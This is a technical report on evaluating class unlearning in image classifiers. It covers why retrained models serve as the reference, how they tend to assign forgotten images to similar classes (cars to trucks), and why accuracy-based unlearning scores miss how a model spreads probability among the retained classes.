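# Retrained models as the reference standard for unlearning evaluation, and why their misclassifications of forgotten classes matter

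## Class unlearning and the reason for comparing with a retrained model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), most of the early work responded to privacy law, in particular the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Researchers have since applied the idea to copyrighted text, poisoned data and dangerous knowledge.

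UK Biobank stores genetic and medical records from half a million people. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) report in *Making AI Forget You* that it wrote to one of them that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. Deleting rows from a database is easy, but researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on Biobank data, and deleting the rows doesn't change those classifiers' parameters.

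Class unlearning is the special case of unlearning in which a model must forget all the training examples of one or more classes. Most experiments on it use small image classifiers, and they usually measure success by comparing the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without those classes.

### A classifier and its three versions

An image classifier takes a picture and computes one number for each class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: if $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, then

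$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities sum to one, so pushing one class down pushes the others up. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) studies the case where a ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer convolutional network, has been trained on the full training set $D$ of 50,000 images and "automobile" must later be removed. Automobile is the forget class, and the other nine are the retained classes. The 5,000 training images of cars make up the forget set $D_f$, and the remaining 45,000 images make up the retain set $D_r$.

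The original model is trained on all of $D$. The retrained model is trained from scratch with the same procedure, but on $D_r$ alone. The unlearned model is the original model after a change that is meant to achieve the same result as retraining with less compute. One such method gives the car images random labels from the other nine classes and trains the model a little longer. Another reverses the training step on the car images, so that the model's error on them rises. Forget accuracy is the share of forget-class images that a model labels correctly, and retained accuracy is the same share for the retained classes.

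### The counterfactual argument

A model that has unlearned the class "automobile" should not classify a picture of a car as an automobile. But its class probabilities must still sum to one, so the probability that "automobile" loses must go to one or more other classes, and the deletion request does not determine which.

The retrained model comes from running the same training procedure without the car images, so its output on a car shows by experiment what the other 45,000 images lead to on their own. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the goal as a form of plausible deniability, in which the provider should hold, after the deletion, a model that training could plausibly have produced without the deleted data. This report calls that goal retrain equivalence.

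If the unlearned and retrained models have the same architecture, settings and retain set, their histories differ in only two respects. The unlearned model was originally trained on cars, and an unlearning method was then applied to it. Any difference between the models that persists over repeated runs must come from one or the other. If it comes from the training on cars, some of their influence remains. If it comes from the method, which may for instance have pushed a score much further than retraining would have, it is more a side effect of unlearning than a remnant of the data. A systematic difference may therefore be a trace of the data, but it doesn't prove that any influence remains. A side effect is still informative, because it reveals that there was something to remove.

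A model's parameters can be very close to those of a retrained model and still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) construct a linear regression in which each training example affects only one weight. That weight is exactly zero unless the example was in the data, so a removal method that shrinks it almost to zero still leaves evidence of the example. Guo and colleagues also concede that their notion of removal is very strong and that a weaker one may satisfy the person who asked for the deletion.

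Comparing with a retrained model also guards against removing too much. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that unlearning in this sense removes only the additional knowledge gained from training on the forget set. If a retrained model gets a forgotten example right by generalising from other data, the unlearned model should too. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024), methods that lack this target overshoot on some images and undershoot on others. Training in reverse can raise the error on a forgotten example without limit, but it should stop at the error a retrained model would have, which is unknown and varies from example to example. As an extreme case, the paper describes a model so damaged that it guesses at random. This model treats forgotten and never-used images alike, so it passes a test that compares only those two groups, but it fails when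 compared with a retrained model.

Retraining with the same procedure is partly a convention. Georgiev and colleagues observe that any useful distribution of models that does not depend on the forget set could serve as the "safe" reference, including ensembles or models trained with a different algorithm. They still use the standard choice, which has the advantage of changing only the data, although some researchers question it on other grounds.

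### Exact and approximate unlearning

Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the training procedure with all its settings and random choices, so that $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the original model and $\mathcal{A}(D_r)$ the retrained one. Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearning method, which takes the original model and the forget set (and often the rest of the data) and returns an altered model. Unlearning is exact if

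$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D_f) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(D_r).$$

The sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means equality in distribution. If we repeated both procedures many times, the first would produce each kind of model as often as the second. Any single pair of runs may still end in quite different weights. Ginart and colleagues gave this definition for deleting a single data point.

For neural networks that is usually too much to hope for. The common relaxation, which Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, stated for sequences of deletions and additions, borrows from differential privacy, the mathematical theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. For a single forget set it reads as follows. A method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

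$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D_f) \in R\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr\big(\mathcal{A}(D_r) \in R\big) + \delta,$$

$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{A}(D_r) \in R\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr\big(\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D_f) \in R\big) + \delta.$$

The set $R$ stands for any property a model might have. The number $\varepsilon \ge 0$ limits the ratio between the probabilities of that property under unlearning and under retraining, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases that exceed this limit. Both inequalities are necessary because an unlearned model may show a property too often or too rarely. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

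For example, let $R$ be the set of all models that label one particular photograph of a car "ship", and suppose that 5% of retraining runs produce such a model. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the share of unlearned models in $R$ must lie between about 3.6% and 6.5%. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and the same $\delta$, it could be nearly 15%.

The same two numbers limit how well anyone can tell the models apart. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, their report on a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, use a result from differential privacy for this. Suppose that a tester receives one model and has to decide whether it is retrained or unlearned. If FPR and FNR are the rates of the two kinds of mistake, then for any decision rule

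$$\text{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FNR} \ge 1 - \delta,$$

and likewise with FPR and FNR exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero, the two error rates sum to at least one, which is no better than guessing. Read in the other direction, the inequality turns a successful test into a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0$, a tester who errs 5% of the time in each direction has shown that $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. Such a tester is close kin to a membership inference attack, a test that tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether given data was in its training set.

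For most approximate unlearning methods on deep networks, nobody can derive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ from theory, so experimenters have to estimate them. A failed attack is only weak evidence that these values are small, since a better attack may exist.

Papers differ in what they compare. Neel and colleagues distinguish a guarantee about everything the algorithm stores from a weaker one about what it publishes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, allow the distance to refer to either parameters or behaviour, provided that the baseline is always retraining without the forget set. If the parameters of unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, so do their outputs on any image. A clear difference in outputs therefore refutes retrain equivalence, but matching outputs on some images do not establish it, because the parameters may still differ in distribution. The definition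 itself seems settled, since *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still starts from retraining on the retain set and the same pair of inequalities.

### A reference made of many models

Training a network involves chance because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Bourtoule and colleagues add that parallel computation can introduce more randomness. Training the car-free ResNet-18 twice with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the initial weights and image order) produces two different networks, which will disagree about some cars. The reference is therefore the whole distribution of models that retraining can produce, rather than any single model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) explicitly uses this distribution as its standard of correct forgetting.

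A difference in weights between an unlearned model and a retrained one does not by itself show that unlearning failed. The gap between the two models is meaningful only relative to the gap between separately retrained models. *AI Engram* (2026) accounts for this when it compares representations, the vectors of internal features that a network computes for an input, using a similarity score called centered kernel alignment. Two models retrained with different seeds score below the perfect value of 1, and the study treats their score as the realistic ceiling for any unlearned model.

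The competition report describes a full comparison, in which the organisers train $N$ original models and $N$ retrained models with different seeds and apply the unlearning method to each original. They then feed one forgotten example to all $2N$ resulting models and measure how well a simple threshold on the output separates the unlearned models from the retrained ones. They repeat this for every forgotten example and combine the results. Testing each example separately is important because two methods with similar overall scores can behave very differently on individual images.

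Chance also enters on the side of the unlearned model, and there it is often the larger problem. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 original ResNet-18 models for each of their image tasks and ran each unlearning method ten times from every one. The common practice is to start from a single original model and repeat only the unlearning. With $I$ original models and $J$ unlearning runs from each, the variance of an average score is

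$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances due to the training seed and to the unlearning seed. If $I$ is 1, the training term stays in full however large $J$ becomes.

How much this matters depends on the method. UNSIR first damages the model with noise built for the forget class, then repairs it on retained data. In whole-class removal, varying only the training seed gave UNSIR's forget accuracy a standard deviation of about six percentage points. Estimating the average to within an interval one point wide would take more than 700 original models. Random relabelling showed almost no variation in forget accuracy. Retrained models typically varied less than unlearned ones, so a few of them may describe the reference reasonably well. A single unlearned model, however, can be unrepresentative of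 its method.

### Too expensive to use, cheap enough to measure against

Ginart and colleagues point out that any learning algorithm can delete data by retraining without it, so the difficulty is entirely computational. Large models can take weeks to train, and deletion requests keep arriving. Retraining achieves $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, as *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) notes, but it requires the computation that unlearning methods are meant to avoid.

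Splitting up the training data makes retraining faster, but only somewhat. Bourtoule and colleagues divide the data into separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote, so a deletion requires retraining only the model whose part contained the data. Unlearning was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, it was only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy (the share of images whose true label is among the five highest-scoring) fell by more than 19 percentage points, though starting from a pre-trained network largely avoided this loss. Removing a whole class is presumably close to the worst case for this method, because every part would contain images of cars, for example, unless someone had planned for their removal.

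Retraining is practical in a small benchmark. Lanyon and colleagues needed about twenty minutes on one graphics processor to train a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR images, so they were able to train 75 of them. Experimenters also have the full training set and the settings of the original run, while an auditor outside the laboratory often has neither. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, object that an evaluation which needs a retrained model defeats the point of not retraining. They have a good case for deployed systems, but small-scale retraining is still a practical way to find out which methods work, since the retrained model is used only for measurement. Scale does limit this approach. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), a study of language models, keeps to small and medium ones because each of its 45 combinations of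 model and seed needs its own retrained reference and independent repeats.

### Removing a class and removing random examples

Much of the field's testing practice comes from a different task, the removal of randomly chosen training data. Zhang and colleagues describe the typical forget set as a random 5 to 20% of the training data. In CIFAR-10, a random 10% is 5,000 images, as many as the entire car class, but with about 500 from each class. A model retrained without them still trains on about 4,500 cars and will label most of the forgotten cars correctly, about as often as it does cars from the test set. High accuracy on the forget set is the right result in this case, so *Representation Unlearning* (2026) does not use forget accuracy for random removal.

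The memorisation score, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work by Feldman, helps to explain the contrast. For a training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ it is

$$\Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}\big(f(x_i) = y_i\big) - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}\big(f(x_i) = y_i\big),$$

the drop in the chance of a correct label when that one image is missing from training. A cat mislabelled "chair" scores high, since no other data would lead a model to that label. An ordinary car scores close to zero, because thousands of other cars do the same work. Unlearning a few ordinary cars therefore requires almost no change to the model. Yet if all 5,000 go together, every one of them loses its label, whatever its individual score was. Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept and call the removal of particular examples "untraining".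 When the forget set contains every training example of the concept, as in class unlearning, they treat the two as the same task, with the same retrained model as the reference.

Class removal also leaves the tester without a convenient substitute for the forgotten images. After random removal, the tester can use ordinary test images, because a retrained model was trained on neither set and both come from the same mixture of classes. After the removal of "automobile", test images of frogs and ships don't show how a model should treat a car, and it is as unclear how the model should treat test images of cars as it is for the training images. In his thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) argues that existing class-unlearning methods went wrong here because their evaluations came from work on random subsets and did not take into account how a retrained model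 behaves.

Forget accuracy becomes almost trivial because no image in the retain set is labeled "automobile". If the network keeps an output for that class, training lowers its logit on every image. If the experimenter removes the output, the model cannot predict the class at all. A retrained model therefore scores zero or close to it, but so does any original model whose owner simply blocks the answer "automobile". The retrained model's predictions across the other nine classes are more informative, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that it tends to label cars as trucks.

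## Observation: how retrained models label images of a class they never saw

### Where the forgotten images go

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found the bias toward "truck" by counting the labels that an original and a retrained ResNet-18 gave to CIFAR-10's car images. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis includes a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted labels, which shows a small share of the car images also labeled "ship".

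The same group then removed each of the ten classes in turn and retrained. The retrained models again labelled the removed images as a few similar classes instead of spreading them over all nine remaining ones. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, saw the same pattern in VGG11, an older eleven-layer network. When retrained without cats, it labelled many cat images as dogs.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured how close the nearest class is by fitting a simple classifier for each retained class. The classifier for trucks, for instance, receives only an image's truck logit and has to separate test images of trucks from test images of the other eight retained classes. They then gave it the truck logits of car images and recorded how many it accepted as trucks. The retained class with the highest acceptance rate counts as the nearest.

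| Dataset | Removed class | Nearest retained class | Removed-class images accepted as the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8 | 3 | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | automobile | truck | 90.10% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | beaver | shrew | 74.87% |

These figures are averages over three retrained ResNet-18 networks. They measure how often an image's logit for the neighbouring class passes the threshold, which is different from how often the network labels the image as that class. A car's truck logit can pass the threshold while its ship logit is higher, or miss the threshold and still be the largest of nine weak logits. Some class has to come first in any ranking, so the size of the figure is more informative than which class ranks first. For beavers, the logit for just one of the 99 candidate classes passed the threshold on three quarters of the images.

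The pattern extends beyond cars. Over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the retrained ResNet-18 averages 95.27% on this measure, and VGG19, a different network, averages 94.10%. The standard deviation is about ten points for both, so some classes have a much closer neighbour than others. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also split CIFAR-10's training images into two parts and trained a car-free network on the part that the original model had not used. The score for cars and trucks fell to 83.1%, which is still high for a network that shared no training images with the original. They conclude that the pattern comes from similarities in the data rather than the architecture. That is plausible, although all these networks are convolutional and all the images are tiny.

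Both the paper and the thesis report that, after unlearning, a model labeled 25% of CIFAR-100 willow tree images as palm tree, 17% as forest and 14% as oak tree. These figures come from an unlearned model, not a retrained one. The thesis also reports a side effect of the same unlearning run: accuracy on maple trees fell from 73% to 47%. Retraining might well give similar percentages for willow trees, since the unlearning method both works propose tries to copy a retrained model's errors, but these figures are not evidence that it does.

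### Why the probability goes to a similar class

The retrained network has no output for "none of these", so it assigns nearly all of the probability to the nine retained classes, whatever the image shows.

How they share it depends on the features the network has learned. The last layer computes each logit from the representation $h(x)$ of the image:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k.$$

The weights $w_k$ determine which features raise the logit of class $k$. To separate trucks from frogs and ships, a network presumably learns to rely on features like wheels, windscreens and stretches of road. Pictures of cars contain these too, so they raise the truck logit. Training never corrects this because the retain set contains no wheeled vehicles with windscreens other than trucks.

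Suppose the network gives a car image a logit of 4 for truck, 2 each for ship and airplane, and 0 for each of the six animals. Truck gets a probability of 72%, ship and airplane about 10% each, and every animal a little over 1%. If the truck logit were only 1 and the other eight were 0, truck would get 25%, but the network would still label the car "truck" because every other class would score lower.

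The original model's mistakes predict fairly well which class the retrained model will choose most often for the forgotten images, but not how strongly it will favor that class. Kodge and colleagues' original VGG11 confused cats with dogs 8.0% of the time, with birds 3.1%, and with any other class 2.0% or less, and the retrained network also labeled many of the cats as dogs. One could try to predict the retrained model's output for a car by deleting "automobile" from the original model's probabilities and rescaling the other nine to sum to one. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that the retrained network favors "truck" much more heavily than these rescaled probabilities do. With frogs removed, it favors a few classes more heavily than the rescaled probabilities do.

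A likely reason lies in what the original model learned from its cars. Its loss on a car is $-\log p_{\text{auto}}$, and the derivative of that loss with respect to the truck logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_{\text{auto}})}{\partial z_{\text{truck}}} = p_{\text{truck}}.$$

Each training step on a car image therefore lowers the truck logit, and lowers it most when the network assigns truck the highest probability. The corrections are strongest for the classes nearest to "automobile". A model retrained without automobile images never receives these corrections, so its tendency to label cars as trucks is not reduced.

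A retrained model can favor one label for the forgotten class even when several classes are about equally similar to it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared the original network's final-layer weights for "automobile" with those for other classes, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Truck scored 0.937, ship 0.922 and airplane 0.919, yet the retrained model labels automobiles as trucks clearly more often than as ships or airplanes.

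### Four clouds of points

Kodge and colleagues built a small two-dimensional example. They drew points from four circular Gaussians, one per class, centred at $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 10,000 training points per class. A five-layer network trained on all four classes labelled 95.60% of the test points correctly. They then retrained it without the class at $(1,1)$, and it scored 97.33% on the remaining three. Their plot of its decisions shows that the retrained network assigns the region around $(1,1)$ to the closest remaining classes.

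The example is simple enough to work out what an ideal classifier would do. With all four classes it would get 95.5% right, so the trained network comes very close to it. Let $\mu_k$ be the centre of cloud $k$. All the centres are equally far from the origin, so, apart from a constant that all classes share, the ideal logits are

$$z_k = \frac{\mu_k \cdot x}{0.5^2} = 4\,\mu_k \cdot x.$$

At the centre of the removed cloud, $x = (1,1)$, the two adjacent classes have a logit of 0 and the class in the opposite corner has a logit of $-8$. Each adjacent class therefore gets a probability of almost exactly 50%, and the opposite class gets less than 0.02%. Random guessing would give each of the three classes a probability of one third.

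Most of the removed points lie away from that centre. The two adjacent logits differ by $8(x_2 - x_1)$, which changes quickly as a point moves off the diagonal. Although the ideal classifier has no information about the removed class, it assigns about 70% of that class's points to one of the two neighbours with a probability above 90%. Its predictions are uncertain only near the diagonal, where the two neighbouring regions meet.

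The even split between two neighbours comes from the symmetry. If the removed cloud were centred at $(0.5, 1)$ instead, about 76% of its points would go to the class at $(-1,1)$. Cars are presumably more like this case, with truck clearly closer than any other class.

A real network may not behave like an ideal classifier where it had no training data. The example shows only that predictions can concentrate in a few classes without any memory of the removed class, because the positions of the other classes are enough to cause this.

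### Along the borders or inside one class

An earlier paper describes the same behaviour rather differently. In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained an All-CNN, a network built almost entirely from convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 and plotted how a version retrained without one class arranges the images. The forgotten images spread out over the plot instead of forming their own cluster, and most of them sit at the borders of the other classes' clusters. Chen and colleagues inferred from these border positions that the network labels the forgotten images with low certainty.

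"Boundary Unlearning" reports that retrained models assign most forgotten images to specific classes rather than random ones. This observation led to an unlearning method, Boundary Shrink, which gives each forgotten image the label of its nearest wrong class.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe cars merging tightly into the neighbouring truck cluster, with little variation among the cars, whereas the other group found the forgotten images spread along borders.

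Much of this disagreement disappears once labels are separated from positions. Both works agree that a retrained model favours particular classes when it labels these images. An image at the edge of the truck cluster can still get the label "truck", so thousands of cars could lie near the border and still be labelled as trucks. The four clouds show how one mechanism can produce both patterns. A removed class midway between two others is split between them, while one closer to a single neighbour mostly gets that neighbour's label. A description based on cars therefore will not fit a class that has several related classes at similar distances.

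The networks also differed. Chen and colleagues trained theirs for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), and after retraining it correctly labelled 85.74% of the test images from the retained classes. The ResNet-18 networks trained for 101 to 201 epochs and reached 94.83%. A longer-trained and more accurate network tends to form tighter clusters, and it may place unfamiliar images deeper inside them.

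The two accounts still conflict on whether cars sit at the edge of the truck cluster or mix with the trucks inside it. Both rely on plots that reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which can distort distances considerably, so neither settles the question.

### How confident the retrained model is

The share of cars that a network labels "truck" is separate from its confidence in those labels. A network could label every car "truck" with a probability of 40%, or label 70% of them "truck" with near certainty. Two retrained models with the same label counts could therefore differ in their probabilities.

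Chen and colleagues measured confidence through the entropy of the output,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probabilities even out. For nine equally likely classes it is about 2.2. A typical training image, with 99.9% on the correct class, has an entropy of about 0.01. The car in the earlier example, with 72% on truck, comes to about 1.0.

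In their experiment, the original model had low entropy on the forget set, as expected for images it had trained on. The retrained model had clearly higher entropy on the same images. Fine-tuning the original model on randomly relabelled forget images raised the entropy much further, well away from the retrained model's distribution. The retrained model's confidence thus appears to lie between that of a model that has learned the images and that of one trained to give arbitrary answers.

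*Source-Free Class Relearning*, by Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), provides similar evidence. The classifier assigns substantially lower confidence to forget-class images that it places in retained classes than to retained images that it labels correctly. But the paper uses this observation to justify an audit of unlearned models, so it is weaker evidence about retrained ones.

Lower confidence is compatible with the strong lean toward truck that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report. A prediction of 72% truck is much less certain than the network's predictions on its own training images, but it is still far from an even spread across the classes. Chen and colleagues compared the retrained model's confidence with the original model's confidence in the correct label, while Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared its predictions with how the original model divides the small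 remaining probability among the other classes.

Retrained models can still be highly confident on some forgotten images. In the four-cloud example, the ideal classifier was more than 90% confident on most of the forgotten samples. A network trained without cars may confidently label a pickup seen from the front as a truck, but might spread its probability across several classes for a small convertible. Average entropy doesn't show this variation between images.

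### Removing random examples instead

None of this happens when the forget set is a random sample of the training data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis reports the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks retrained after the removal of a random 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10's training images:

| Share removed | Accuracy on forgotten images | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy on retained training images |
|---|---|---|---|
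| 10% | 94.49% | 94.33% | 100% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 91.85% | 100% |

The first two columns are nearly equal, as expected, and a strong membership inference attack could not distinguish the forgotten images from the test images. The attack's score is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that it ranks a random image from one group above a random image from the other, so 50% is no better than guessing. It scored 50.00% after the smaller removal and 50.01% after the larger. The same attack scored 64.17% and 69.05% when comparing retained training images with test images, because the network is more confident on images it has trained on.

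A model retrained without a random set of images is somewhat less confident on those images than the original model and mislabels a few more of them. When a whole class is removed, the retrained model mislabels every image of that class, because the correct label is no longer available. Chen and colleagues' retrained All-CNN scored 0% on the removed class, on training and test images alike. In both tasks, the retrained model should treat forgotten training images like test images of the same kind. After the removal of "automobile", for example, a car from the old training set and a car from the test set are equally new to the network, and it is likely to label both as trucks.

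### Removing part of a class

Removing a sub-class falls between these two cases. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five, and a classifier can train on the superclass labels alone. If the experimenter then removes every willow image, the maples, oaks, palms and pines still have the label "trees", so a retrained model can label a willow correctly without having seen one.

The mechanism described above suggests that a retrained model will label a forgotten image correctly when the retained images most similar to it belong to the same superclass. Dog breeds, of which ImageNet has 118, would be an easy case. Kodge and colleagues found that an original vision transformer, a different type of network from the convolutional ones, confused Tibetan terriers mostly with two other breeds, the Shih Tzu (about 10%) and the Lhasa Apso (about 8%). If the only label were "dog", a model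 retrained without Tibetan terriers would presumably still get nearly all of them right, so an unlearned model that got them wrong would have forgotten too much.

Beavers might give the opposite result. CIFAR-100 groups them with dolphins, otters, seals and whales as aquatic mammals, but their nearest retained class in the retrained ResNet-18 was the shrew, a small mammal. A model retrained on superclass labels without beavers might therefore put many of them in the wrong group. This is a conjecture, since a network trained on 20 broad labels may learn different features from one trained on 100 narrow ones. If it holds, the correct accuracy on a forgotten sub-class could be anywhere from near zero to the level of ordinary test images, and an experimenter would have to retrain a model to measure it.

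## Argument: what a test of the forgotten class alone cannot detect

Retrained models divide the probability for a car among the nine retained labels in a characteristic way. Accuracy-based scores, which *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes as the most widely used, measure only whether the model still predicts "automobile". The problem with these scores is partly algebraic.

### The usual scores

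*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a standard group of measures. Unlearning accuracy is one minus the model's accuracy on the forgotten data. Retained accuracy and test accuracy are used to check that the model still works. When a whole class is forgotten, test accuracy excludes that class's test images.

Membership inference efficacy is the share of forgotten images that an attack takes for images the model never trained on:

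$$\text{MIA-efficacy} = \frac{TN}{|D_f|},$$

where $TN$ is the number of forgotten images that the attack classes as non-members. The attack relies on confidence, meaning the probability that the model gives to an image's true label. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, fit such an attack on equal numbers of retained training images and test images and then apply it to the forget set. They report the complement, $1 - TN/|D_f|$, so a result of 100% in one paper can be the same as 0% in another. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) also describes attacks that use the entropy of the output, or simply whether the label is correct.

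Jia and colleagues take the retrained model's value as the target for each measure, so they average the absolute gaps between the unlearned and retrained models. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) instead uses a "tug-of-war" score, which subtracts the gap on each of the forget, retain and test sets from one and multiplies the three results. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) still uses it as one of two main scores.

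Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, extend the product to four factors and call it AGL, for "average gap of logit-based metrics". Despite the name it is a product, and it uses accuracies rather than logits. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on a set of images $S$. Then

$$\text{AGL} = \big(1-\Delta(D_f)\big)\big(1-\Delta(D_r)\big)\big(1-\Delta(D_f^{\text{test}})\big)\big(1-\Delta(D_r^{\text{test}})\big).$$

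A perfect match scores 1. The printed formula repeats the third factor and omits the fourth, but the published values fit the version given here. For gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forget set, the gaps are 1.5, 64.6, 1.5 and 64.3 percentage points. With these gaps, the version given here produces 0.12, as in the paper's table, while the printed formula produces 0.34.

### Comparing zero with zero

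A retrained model's forget accuracy is zero almost by construction. Kim and colleagues removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and retrained a ResNet-50 on the rest, and it scored 0.0% on the removed classes, for training and test images alike. Jia and colleagues' results for a retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show how different the targets are when the forget set is a random sample:

| Score of the retrained model | One class removed | Random 10% removed |
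|---|---|---|
| Unlearning accuracy | 100% | 5.41% |
| Membership inference efficacy | 100% | 13.12% |
| Retained accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 94.83% | 94.42% |

After random removal, a method can score above or below the first two targets. Gradient ascent had an unlearning accuracy of 7.54%, which is too high, and a method based on influence functions (estimates of how far each training example moved the weights) had 2.03%, which is too low. In class removal, the target is at the end of the scale, so suppressing "automobile" more strongly can only bring the score closer to the retrained model's or keep it there.

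The easiest way to reach the target is to delete the output unit for "automobile". Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning: Linear Filtration for Logit-based Classifiers*, call this naive unlearning and use it as their baseline. Jia and colleagues mention that the original code for Fisher forgetting, a method that adds noise to the weights, also removes the forgotten class's output.

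Deleting the output also does well on the other measures. Confidence in "automobile" becomes zero, which is below any sensible threshold, so the attack classes every car as a non-member. Accuracy on the retained classes cannot fall, because "automobile" is a wrong answer for every retained image, and removing it cannot make a correct prediction incorrect.

Once forget accuracy is zero on training and test images, two of the four factors in AGL equal 1 and the score measures only retained accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the original ResNet-50 is 4.1 points from the retrained one on retained training images and 0.9 points on retained test images. Blocking the 100 forgotten answers in the original model would therefore give an AGL of $0.959 \times 0.991$, or about 0.95. The score would probably be a little lower, because blocking also corrects some mistakes on retained images,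 which widens the gap from the retrained model. Seven of the nine unlearning methods in their comparison scored 0.92 or less.

Jeon and colleagues ran a slightly more elaborate version of this trick. They froze every layer of a ResNet-18 except the last and trained that layer to copy the original model's outputs with the forget class's logit set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds, while the five methods they compared it with took roughly 30 to 60 times as long. Unlearning accuracy was 100%, and the membership inference score was closer to the retrained model's than any other method's. It also came second on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the two models' full output distributions rather than one class only. This suggests that the original model's outputs, with "automobile" masked, can be closer to a retrained model's than the outputs of methods that alter the whole network.

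Some papers, such as *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025), still interpret a forget accuracy of zero as complete forgetting of the target classes.

Membership inference efficacy has limited value as an additional test. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent scored 98%, against 100% for retraining, although it had cut accuracy on the retained training images to 11.4%. They conclude that membership inference attacks suit tests of removing individual examples better than tests of removing a class. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) found that small changes to the balance of training and test images could move most of its attack scores to any value between 0 and 1.

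### Moving probability among the retained classes

Let $f$ be the forget class, and let $S$ be any score that depends on a model's outputs only through $p_f(x)$, the probability it gives to $f$ on each forgotten image $x$. Suppose a second model gives the probabilities $q_k(x)$. Then

$$q_f(x) = p_f(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in D_f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S(q) = S(p),$$

$$\text{while the other } q_k(x) \text{ need only satisfy } \sum_{k \neq f} q_k(x) = 1 - p_f(x).$$

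The score therefore stays the same however the second model divides the remaining probability among truck, ship, frog and the others. Subtracting the retrained model's score does not help, because that only shifts both results by the same amount. The problem is greatest when $p_f$ is zero, where unlearning is supposed to end up, because all of the probability can then be divided among the other classes without changing the score.

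Confidence-based membership inference is a score of this kind. Forget accuracy is not quite, because it also depends on the highest probability among the other classes. With ten classes, though, a probability below 0.1 for "automobile" can never be the highest, since at least one of the other nine must be above 0.1. In that range every forgotten image counts as an error, whichever class the model predicts instead. The retained factors in AGL don't detect the difference either, because they are computed from images of retained classes, such as frogs and ships. Two models with the same predictions on those images get the same AGL even if they assign cars to completely different classes, provided that neither classifies a car as an automobile.

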